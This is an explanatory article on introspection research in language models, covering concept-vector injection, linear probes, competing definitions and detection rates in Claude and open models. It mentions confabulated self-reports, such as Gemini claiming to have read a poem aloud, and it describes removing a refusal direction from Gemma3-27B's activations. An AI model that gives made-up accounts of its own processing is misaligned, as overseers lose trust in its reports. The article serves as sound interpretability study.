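# Kinds of introspection in machine learning systems, and why they are not equivalent

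## Internal states, and the ways to change, read and ask about them

In people, introspection is the examination of one's own thoughts and feelings. Machine learning researchers use the word for several things that a large language model (a neural network that produces text by predicting one piece of it at a time) might do: report a disturbance that an experimenter has planted in its internal computation, correctly answer where a word came from, report the size of some internal quantity, or forecast its own behaviour. Sometimes they also use it when an outside tool recovers the information and the model reports nothing. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, and researchers measure them in different ways. The experiments all concern the numbers that a model computes between taking in a text and producing the next word.

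### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Each layer then computes an update from the numbers it receives and adds the update to them. The numbers at a given layer and token are called activations, and the list that the layers update at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

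Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention brings in information from other token positions, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is already at one position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write a layer as two additions. If h_(ℓ−1) is the residual stream after layer ℓ−1, and m_ℓ is its value halfway through layer ℓ, then

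m_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = m_ℓ + MLP(m_ℓ)

This leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Applying the two lines at each layer in turn makes the state at any layer equal to the embedding plus everything the components have added so far. An addition stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. So a researcher who adds a vector partway up the stack is doing the same kind of thing that a layer does, and no label marks the vector as coming from outside the model.

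After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. The model then draws its next token from these probabilities. Suppose only two answers are possible, with a logit of 1 for "yes" and 4 for "no". The probability of "yes" is then about 5%. If a change inside the model raises the "yes" logit to 3, the probability rises to 27%. "No" is still more likely, so someone who looks only at the most likely answer will miss the change.

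Attention matters here because a question about an internal state often comes later in the text than the state itself. At each position, an attention head (one of several units that run in parallel) computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The head gives more weight to values whose keys match the query better, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream. The head computes keys and values from the residual stream, so they carry traces of the state at the earlier position as well as of the word there. No position attends to later ones, so these keys and values stay fixed as the text grows, and the model stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

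So there is a physical route from an earlier state to a later answer. But a given model might not use it to answer questions about itself, because the same cache also carries the plain text, and the model may be able to work out a good answer from that alone.

### Changing a state

Researchers can deliberately make the concept of bread active inside a model while it reads "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", even though nobody has mentioned bread. They then know the right answers to questions about this internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, includes bread in its list of concepts and this sentence in its list of texts. *Signs of introspection in large language models* (Anthropic, 2025), an account of the same work for general readers, pairs them in one of its examples.

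To get a vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at the last token before the answer, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words in the same request. The subtraction takes out what all such requests have in common and leaves, roughly, what is particular to bread. Injection then means adding the result to the residual stream while the model processes some other text. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, who repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models, write the two steps as

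v_c = a_c − a_baseline

h' = h + αv_c

where a_c stands for the activations for the concept, a_baseline for those on neutral prompts, and α for the strength of the injection.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let a_baseline = (1, 1) and let the activations for bread be a_c = (4, 5). The concept vector is v_c = (3, 4), which has length 5. At some token of the painting sentence the state is h = (2, −1). With a strength of 2,

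h' = (2, −1) + 2 × (3, 4) = (8, 7).

The original state is still part of the sum, but the new state lies well beyond (4, 5), the point produced by a real request about bread. A strong injection can so put a model into states that ordinary text may never produce. Lindsey found that at high strengths the concept dominated the model's output, and that at still higher strengths the output was often garbled.

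The technique, known as steering, predates its use in introspection research. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on one prompt ("Hate") from those on another ("Love") and added the difference to its activations to change what it wrote. A single pair gives a noisy vector, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduces the noise by using hundreds of pairs. The effect of steering on a model's writing makes introspection harder to test. A model with a bread vector in its activations tends to write about bread anyway, so the word "bread" in an answer is weak evidence that the model has registered anything about its own state.

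It therefore matters where and for how long the researchers inject. In Lindsey's main experiment the injection starts just before the question and lasts through the whole answer, so the vector also acts directly on every word of the answer. In a different experiment, on whether models confuse concepts with text, Lindsey injected only over the tokens of the sentence. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, go further in separating the two. They inject into layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer model while it fills its cache for a fixed opening exchange, switch the injection off, and only then put the question. Whatever effect remains must have come through the cache. (Their strength setting is 20, while Lindsey's usual one is 2. The vectors come from different recipes and go into different numbers of layers, so the two figures are not on one scale.)

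All this assumes that the vector represents the concept it is labeled with. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked their vectors by ordinary steering and found, for instance, that the one for cats made the model talk about cats. Lindsey acknowledges that a concept vector may have meanings for the model beyond the intended one.

### Reading a state

The simplest way to read a state is to measure how far it extends in the direction of the concept. In the example, the bread vector scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the state entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.4 before the injection and 10.4 after it. As Barez and colleagues explain, this projection approximately measures how strongly a concept is present, provided that the concept corresponds to a straight direction in activation space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has not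 been rigorously proved. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of the state, and rises from 0.18 to 0.98 in the example.

A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples instead. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher runs the model on many texts, records the activations, labels each record ("bread" or "not bread"), and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples kept out of the training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues recorded activations while a small model, Llama-3-8B, processed true and false statements. After some preliminary processing of the activations, a classifier on layer 12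 told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on a test set.

For the two-dimensional model, suppose training yields w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −2.75. The probe then gives −1.75 for the baseline state (1, 1) and +1.75 for the bread state (4, 5), so it classifies both correctly. For the painting sentence without injection, it gives −2.25, which the logistic function (softmax for two options) converts into a 10% probability of bread. The injection raises the score to 4.75 and the probability to 99%. The probe works even though its direction differs somewhat from that of the concept vector.

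The model produces no words in this procedure. The probe is a separate program, and if it succeeds, the information is decodable, meaning that an outside reader can recover it from the activations. A failure shows less, because the information can be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes this distinction from the probing literature.

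### Asking the model and scoring the answer

The remaining method is to ask the model a question in words. Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. A second language model grades the answer. To count as a success, an answer must be coherent, affirm the injection and name the right concept, and it must not mention the concept before affirming the injection. Lederman and Mahowald grade detection and identification separately. If the injected concept is bread and the model says it detects a thought about apples, Lindsey counts a failure, while Lederman and Mahowald count a detection with a wrong identification. Success rates from the two papers therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

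Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mostly read the probability of "yes" directly from the logits instead of sampling written answers. This detects small shifts with little compute. Detecting a change from 0.2% to 0.3% by sampling would take many thousands of answers.

Each of these scores requires trials with an injection and control trials without one. The true positive rate is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injection, and the false positive rate is the share of control trials on which it reports one. Both rates are needed because a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% on each. Claude Opus 4.1, at its best layer and strength, met all of Lindsey's criteria on about 20% of injection trials and gave no false positives in 100 controls. The number of controls also matters. Lederman and Mahowald report no false positives in 30 controls for one of their models, but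 a model with an underlying false positive rate of 5% would also give none in 30 controls about one time in five.

Some papers combine the two rates into a single accuracy. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues average the true positive rate with the true negative rate, which is the share of controls where the model correctly denies an injection. In one of their conditions, "yes" has a probability of 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without, so the accuracy is the average of 39.9% and 99.2%, or about 70%.

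Chance level is the score that guessing would earn. It is 50% on that average, and 10% in a test of Lindsey's where a grader matches the model's answer to one of ten words. When the model can answer with any word, chance level has no fixed value, because the model may produce certain words more often whatever its activations contain. For graded scores, such as a probe's output or the probability of "yes", researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen injection trial scores higher than a randomly chosen control trial. An AUC of 0.5 matches guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

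### Six questions about the same state

With bread injected over the painting sentence, a researcher can ask at least six things, and a different fact settles each of them.

| Question | Name | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model report that something is unusual? | Detection | Whether the researchers injected anything on that trial |
| Can it name bread? | Identification | Which concept they injected |
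| Can it tell that it did not read the word "bread"? | Source attribution | The text of the prompt, together with the record of the injection |
| Can a probe find bread? | Decodability | The probe's output, checked against that record |
| Can the model report how strongly bread is active? | State report | An independent measurement, such as the projection of 10.4 |
| Can it foresee how bread will affect its behaviour? | Self-prediction | What it then does, for example whether it suggests a sandwich when a user asks about lunch |

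These answers can differ. A probe may put the probability of bread at 99% while the model answers that nothing is unusual. The model may report an injection but name apples, or it may produce the word "bread" because the vector makes that word more likely, without having detected anything. It may name bread correctly but then claim that the sentence was about a bakery. It may get the concept and the source right but rate the strength at 5 out of 10 whether α is 1 or 8. And it may predict the sandwich correctly only because it suggests sandwiches to most people who ask about lunch, so it would have made the same prediction without the injection.

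## When a report about an internal state counts as introspection

A self-report must be more than true to count as introspection. Lindsey gives the example of a language model that correctly calls itself a transformer, which it may have learned to say in training, without inspecting anything inside itself. Researchers disagree about what else to require, and some would call a result introspection where others would attribute it to ordinary inference or a simple detector.

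### An accurate report with a causal link to the state

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give the least demanding definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They deliberately do not require privileged access, which in philosophy means a way of knowing one's own states that other people lack.

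The definition excludes an account by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro of how it wrote a poem about elephants. The account listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan think the account most likely imitated human self-descriptions in the training data. Even the more plausible steps were probably not based on what happened inside the model as it wrote the poem.

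They do accept a report of sampling temperature. The user can set this number, and the software divides every logit by it before applying softmax. In the earlier example with logits of 1 for "yes" and 4 for "no", the probability of "yes" is about 5% at a temperature of 1, 0.2% at 0.5 and 12% at 1.5. Higher temperatures therefore make unlikely words more likely to be chosen. The division happens after the last layer, so temperature can affect the model's activations only through the chosen words that are fed back into the model.

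When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none. They then told it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model inferred its answer from that style. Comșa and Shanahan offer these as illustrations and say that the model's judgement was not always accurate.

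Whether a report counts as introspection depends largely on which causal processes qualify. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that the definition must specify the required process in detail to be plausible.

### The temperature test

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature, wakes her and shows her the reading, and she says that she has a fever. Her report is accurate and her temperature caused it, but anyone in the room could have said the same. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection in AI as a process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

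They then ran the elephant task on a larger scale, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which gave 567 responses per model. All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

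A second study used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and of 1.5 or above, at most 324 per model. Song and colleagues compared three kinds of judgement:

- **Self-reflection:** the model judges its temperature in the same response in which it writes the sentence.
- **Within-model prediction:** the same model sees the sentence and a description of the prompt in a new conversation, and judges the temperature of whatever model wrote it.
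- **Across-model prediction:** a different model does this.

Accuracy was no better than chance, which is 50% when half the sentences come from each end of the range. Self-reflection was no more accurate than prediction by other models.

A model could in principle have an advantage here because it computes its own probabilities for each word. It might detect that it had drawn a word it had rated as unlikely, while another model would have to guess at those probabilities. Song and colleagues found no sign of this advantage. However, the accuracy figure is a coarse measure, because a model that answers "HIGH" to every crazy sentence and "LOW" to every factual one is right on half of each. Two thirds of the prompts therefore pull the score towards 50%, however well the model can do on neutral ones. The result is also a problem for Comșa and Shanahan by their own definition. Reports at chance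 level are not accurate, so across these prompts the four models fail to meet even that lightweight definition.

### Which outsider?

Privileged access is access that another party lacks, and definitions differ on who that party is. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses another model. Under its definition, a model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if it correctly reports the fact when asked and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not.

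Binder and colleagues would not count "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" as introspection, because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o" probably doesn't count either, since the fact is likely to be in the training data or the prompt. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" counts depends on the model's history. If its training included many corrections of its arithmetic, M2 could draw the same conclusion from them, but without any such corrections the report could be introspective. Their experiments test whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. They give M2 examples of M1's behaviour instead of the full training data, and assume that the two are roughly equivalent for this task.

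The definition leaves open how M1 accesses the fact. One proposed mechanism is self-simulation. If asked whether its answer to a question would be an even number, the model could compute the answer internally and then check whether it is even. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes something close to this in its definition, describing introspection as latent reasoning over a model's own policy, that is, unwritten reasoning about how the model would respond.

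*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can access it because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. The paper uses hunger as a human example. You know that you are hungry without observing yourself, while others have to infer it from your face or your words.

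Whether a report counts as introspection depends on who is observing the model. Suppose a model has a stable preference for cheap flights and reports it correctly when asked. Someone who sees only that conversation cannot check the report, but someone who can also ask the model to choose between a few flights soon can. Under Song and colleagues' definition, it then matters how much computation those extra questions take compared with the report.

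It is also harder to decide whether a report is introspective when a third party has access to the model's activations. Song and colleagues would count a report as introspective if a third party needed a computationally intensive probe to get the same information. A linear probe takes very little compute to run once trained, but training it may have taken thousands of labelled examples. The definition does not specify whether this training counts as part of the computation, or whether having the probe is already "special knowledge". If third parties may use trained probes, a model could report an injected concept quite reliably and its report would still not count as introspective, because the probe is more reliable.

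### The route from the state to the report

Lindsey's definition concerns the route by which the information reaches the answer. It has four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state is true.
- **Grounding:** the description causally depends on the aspect of the state that it describes, so that if the state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly.
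- **Internality:** the influence does not pass through text that the model has already produced.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has internally registered a fact about its own state before or while reporting it, and the report derives from that.

A model can accurately report a change in its internal state without the report being grounded in that state. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) to make risky choices, and it then describes itself as fond of risk. The training may have produced the choices and the description separately, so that the model would still describe itself this way if the preference were removed. The Alignment Forum post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this causal bypassing, where an intervention leads a model to report a changed state accurately, but by a path that does not depend on the state. The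 post argues that this threatens a broad set of tests, and names concept injection as the only experiment known to its authors that rules it out.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning taught models to report low-level signals in their own activations through a mechanism that bypassed those signals. Intervening on the signals during training largely forced the reports to depend on them. The paper takes no position on whether pretrained models have privileged access. Testing that would need a different experiment, such as training another model to predict the first one's reports, because a report can be grounded even if an outsider could have made it just as well.

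Internality rules out the temperature reports, since the model infers its temperature from a sentence it has written. It also rules out cases where a model realises it is obsessed with a topic after reading several of its own sentences about it. The essay *Introspection in LLMs* objects to making this a hard rule, because a transformer can do only a limited amount of work in a single forward pass (the computation that leads to one token), and people face no comparable limit when they reflect on themselves. Once a model has written something, it is difficult to tell direct knowledge from inference, but the essay treats this as a shortcoming of current measurements that should not decide what counts as introspection. That seems right about the concept, but internality is still useful in an experiment because it rules out the possibility that the model has merely read its own text.

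Lindsey uses a thought experiment to introduce the requirement of metacognitive representation. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about while researchers stimulate neurons that make it more likely to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about" and completes the sentence with "love" because that is now the most likely word. The report is accurate, it depends on the stimulated state, and no earlier output revealed the answer. But before it said the word, the model had no internal representation of the fact that it was thinking about love. Lindsey considers this a direct translation of a state into language and does not count it as introspection.

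Lindsey avoids this problem by asking whether the model notices any unexpected thought, because a push towards the word "love" does not by itself make the model answer "yes". He argues that a model that says "yes" when a state is injected and "no" otherwise must have somehow recognised that the state was present, although it may have recognised only that something was unusual. He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that he does not demonstrate the representations such recognition would involve.

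### Does the model have to represent its own states?

Whether that evidence is enough depends on what a metacognitive representation is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense, privileged access and second-order computation. A first-order state represents something about the task, such as that a film review is favourable, while a second-order state represents something about a first-order state, such as that the model guessed its answer.

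They argue that without the second condition, far too much would count as introspection, because a language model uses its hidden states for everything it does. A model that classifies a review as positive computes the answer from its activations, and nobody calls this introspection. The model may still be doing the same kind of thing if researchers define the label by the activations themselves, for example by whether a projection is large or small, and the model learns to predict it. Singh and colleagues compare this with programming, where any program uses values in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

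The sentiment case does not quite prove the need for second-order computation, because it already fails on privileged access, since anyone can read the review. A harder case from Singh and colleagues is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a hidden state (its length as a vector) exceeds a threshold. If injections make states longer, the rule will detect them reliably. Someone who sees only the prompt cannot do this, and the report depends directly on the state. Yet the rule, as Singh and colleagues put it, does not monitor the state as such.

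Applied to these cases, the definitions give different verdicts:

| Definition | Temperature inferred from own text | Push to say "love" | Sentiment of a review | Norm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Counts, if accurate | Counts | Counts, if phrased as a self-report | Counts |
| Binder and colleagues | Does not count, if M2 sees the text | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
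| Song and colleagues | Does not count | Counts, unless outsiders can cheaply read activations | Does not count | Counts, with the same proviso |
| Lindsey | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Disputed |
| Singh and colleagues | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

Most of the recent argument is about the disputed cell. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) accept Lindsey's criteria and deny that anomaly detection is a rival explanation to introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report of it is grounded and internal, and does not translate the change directly into an answer. Lederman and Mahowald also use "introspection" for a mechanism that detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They compare this mechanism to the psychologists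 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human self-knowledge, in which people confabulate explanations of their own behaviour. If much human introspection works this way, a stricter definition would exclude it too.

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds. David Armstrong and William Lycan defended inner-sense theories, in which a kind of internal perception scans first-order states. David Rosenthal's theory replaces the perception with a higher-order thought about the state. Peter Carruthers holds that people mostly interpret themselves with the same inferences they use to understand others. According to Alex Byrne's transparency account, a person finds out whether she believes it is raining by considering the weather, without looking inward.

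Comșa and Shanahan side with the inferential tradition, and a model that infers its temperature from its own prose fits that tradition well. On a transparency account, a model could answer "Do you believe that Paris is the capital of France?" by working out what the capital of France is, without needing to represent a belief. Singh and colleagues argue against a stronger claim, that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states. They do not deny that inferential and transparency accounts are easier to satisfy, and they say that they do not attribute the stronger claim to the researchers they criticise, who define their terms functionally. They object that readers can take a phrase like "introspective awareness" to mean the stronger claim.

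The dispute is therefore partly about words, but it is also factual, because a mechanism that represents the model's own processing should behave differently from one that is merely triggered by it. Singh and colleagues draw here on what the philosopher William Ramsey called the job description challenge in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Calling something a representation has to explain more than calling it a reliable link in a causal chain. For example, the bimetallic strip in an old thermostat bends as the temperature changes, but describing it as a representation of temperature adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. A norm detector wired to produce the sentence "my activations were altered" faces the same challenge.

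Singh and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that would help, none of them conclusive:

- **Generalisation:** a state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to various relevant kinds of abnormality.
- **Use:** other processes should draw on it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer or correct a confidence estimate.
- **Separation from the cue:** if someone claims that a norm detector represents interventions, researchers should look at long states without an intervention and at interventions that leave the norm low.

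Zou and colleagues provide some evidence on the role of a vector's norm, or length. They showed three open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, ten labelled tokens, injected a concept vector at one token and asked the models which one. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, the models named the right position on 48%, 72% and 84% of trials. The researchers then replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, in 180,000 trials per model. Accuracy fell to 0.8%, 6.7% and 0%, and the models reported an injection about as often as when nothing was injected, or less often.

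In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given state. Adding one at the lowest strength used, three times the length of the original activation, therefore makes the state about √(1 + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times as long. The imagined rule, a norm threshold, would have fired, so these models do not work that way. However, the comparison is somewhat lopsided because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that the models located best but did not select the random vectors.

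The same result also counts against the stronger reading, that the models represent the fact that their activations were altered. A model that did so should report a random vector as well as one for bread, since adding either alters the activations. These models detected something narrower, perhaps the presence of a meaningful concept that the text gave no reason for. Zou and colleagues could answer that a monitor may be limited in what it detects, as the eye cannot see ultraviolet light, and Singh and colleagues allow that a representation of a narrow property may generalise narrowly.

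Zou and colleagues also argue that the model does not translate the injection directly into a report. They found one group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports a position at all, and another that helps select which one. When they reset the first group to its uninjected values, the model still answered "none" much more often than under ordinary injection, even though the second group still supplied the position. This is evidence of an intermediate step, but a detector joined to a pointer would have one too. The result does not show whether the step represents the model's own state or merely responds to it. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no criterion for testing this directly, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

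## Detecting that an internal state has been altered

Researchers can measure detection without settling what a model represents. They only need to check whether it reports an injection more often when there has been one than when there has not. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, express the condition as

P(detect | injection) > P(detect | no injection)

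with the true positive rate on the left and the false positive rate on the right. Their results for Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, illustrate it. The base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant, reported an injection on about 40% of injection trials. It also reported one on 42.3% of controls, so it detected nothing. The finished assistant reported an injection on just 10.8% of injection trials at a strength of 2, but never on a control, which makes it the better detector.

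### Lindsey's injected-thoughts experiment

Most research on detection builds on an experiment in which Lindsey injected concepts into Claude models. He took 50 random words, such as "bread" and "secrecy", and computed a vector for each by the subtraction described earlier. The injection began at the line break before "Trial 1", the words that introduce the question, so it altered the model's activations during the question but not during the earlier explanation of the experiment. Lindsey injected each vector into the layer it came from, and repeated the procedure at several strengths and at layers spread across the network.

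Claude Sonnet 4 checks that each answer is coherent, affirms an injected thought, identifies the right concept, and gives the affirmation before mentioning the concept. The order matters because the vector keeps acting while the model writes. It can make the model produce an odd word, and the model can then infer from that word that something is wrong. Lindsey counts as a failure one answer in which the model denied any injection, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", broke off, and then announced an injected thought about amphitheaters.

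Claude Opus 4.1's success rate of about 20% is a peak, since Lindsey chose the layer (roughly two thirds of the way up the network) and the strength (2) at which the model did best. The model gave no false positives in 100 controls. Its real false-positive rate is probably below 3%, because a model with a 3% rate would get through 100 controls without a false positive only about once in twenty times.

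The 20% is also only a lower bound on Opus 4.1's detection rate at this setting, because it leaves out answers that affirm the injection but name the wrong concept or none. The detection rate can be much higher. Macar and colleagues report detection both with and without correct naming, and at the setting where Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections, it detected and correctly named only 4.6%. No fixed factor converts one rate into the other, because models differ in how well they name what they detect.

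Most of Opus 4.1's answers were failures. At low strengths, it usually said that it noticed nothing. It missed some concepts even at strengths that were sufficient for others, so weak injections don't explain all the misses. Sometimes it denied an injection in words that the vector had plainly influenced. With "ocean" injected, for example, it said that it detected no thought and that the ocean remained calm. With "vegetables" injected at a high strength, it once answered, "fruits and vegetables are good for me," which doesn't address the question. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it had some success in every category of word.

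Lindsey also injected random vectors. Opus 4.1 detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials. A random vector has no corresponding concept to name, so this figure measures detection alone, unlike the 20%. Concept vectors with their signs reversed also have no obvious meaning, but they worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. The words the model gave for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

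The comparison with random vectors suggests that something besides the size of the disturbance matters. But two vectors of equal length can affect a model's processing to different degrees. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a set of tests for open models, therefore specifies a control with the same impact as the concept vector. This is hard to arrange. The control's impact matched in one model and was too large in a second, and the other six models were tested with vectors of standard length.

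The explanation at the start of Lindsey's prompt also contributes to the result. When he left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 answered "yes" on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested the model had noticed the concept. Macar and colleagues likewise found more false positives and fewer detections in two open models when the prompt did not mention injections.

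Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, but among the other seven, more capable models were not consistently better. The 20% figure therefore describes one model from 2025, and extrapolating from it to the frontier models of 2026 would be a mistake. None of the base models he tested reported injections more often than they gave false positives.

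### Detection rates in open models

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other nouns. They ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama, varying the word, layer and strength. Averaged over strengths, Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% for injections at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30, and Llama's from 4.3% at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30. Qwen gave no false positives in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. With so few controls, a false positive rate of a few percent could go unnoticed, which would matter little for a detection rate of 54% but could account for one of 4%.

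These percentages exclude incoherent answers. Suppose 60 of 100 injection trials end in garbled text and the model reports an injection in 20 of the remaining 40. Lederman and Mahowald's method gives a detection rate of 50%, while under Lindsey's scoring the success rate could not exceed 20%, even if the model named every concept correctly. For Llama, Lederman and Mahowald also kept only injection strengths at which at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and detection reached at least 25% at the best layer. The second requirement selects for the result they wanted to measure, and detection was substantially lower at the weaker strengths they left out.

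The results above look like this side by side:

| Model | Reports an injection | Reports and names it | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best layer and strength | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, layer 30 | 53.9% of coherent answers | At most 13.9% (reached at layer 70) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, layer 30 | 31.7% of coherent answers | 12.9% of coherent answers | 0 of 50 |
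| Gemma3-27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

Results vary among other open models. Singh and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected injections at a fair rate with very few false positives, while Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. They remark that if such results are evidence of introspection, Llama-3.1-70B is much better at it than Lindsey's Claude. However, Llama had an easier task, because in their test the model only had to choose between "injection" and "no injection" and did not have to name the concept. Their results also depended on the wording of the prompt.

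A model can detect an injected vector even if the injection stops before the model answers. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen reported injections nearly as often as when it continued. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also end the injection early. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave "yes" the 39.9% probability mentioned earlier when the prompt included a document arguing that introspection in AI is possible. Without the document, that probability fell to 0.3%, while the false positive rate fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

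A low detection rate can therefore mean that a model is reluctant to report an injection. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts, so they tested this by removing a direction associated with refusal from Gemma3-27B's activations. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model may just have needed less evidence before it said "yes". Suppose that the evidence for an injection follows two normal distributions of equal width, one for controls and one for injection trials. If a detector that scores 63.8% and 7.3% had its threshold raised until it detected only 10.8% of injections, it would give false positives on about 0.1% of controls. A test with a modest number of controls would very likely show none. The figures are therefore compatible with a model that was equally sensitive before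 and after the change, which fits Macar and colleagues' view that ordinary testing underestimates the ability.

Macar and colleagues also traced the ability to one stage of training in another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers, OLMo reported injections more often on control trials than on injection trials. It first distinguished the two correctly after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. When the researchers ran their own DPO training, the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 14.4 percentage points. Shuffling the preferences reduced the difference to 0.6 points. No single subject area in the training data was necessary for the effect. Preference training seems to produce the ability as a by-product, partly by teaching the model to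 say "no" when nothing has been injected.

### Does injection simply make "yes" likelier?

The main rival explanation for the results is that an injected vector raises the logit of "yes" whatever the question. Control trials contain no vector, so their false positive rate would stay at zero while the true positive rate rose. The model would then satisfy the inequality at the start of this section even if it also said "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". Testing this explanation requires asking such questions under the same injection.

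Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". At a strength of 2, the injections did not increase the rate of "yes". Lederman and Mahowald extended the test to 20 questions, with 750 injection trials per question for each model. They found that the rate of "yes" rose clearly on only one of the questions each model had answered "no" before injection. Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits on 22.7% of trials, and Llama said that snakes have eyelids on 11.2%.

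Such questions can miss a bias, because the model may be much surer that their answer is "no" than it is about injections. Suppose a vector raises the logit of "yes" by 4 relative to that of "no". If the logit of "no" was previously 3 higher on the injection question, the probability of "yes" rises to 73%. If it was 8 higher on whether humans can breathe underwater, the probability rises only to about 2%, and the written answers will almost never reveal the shift.

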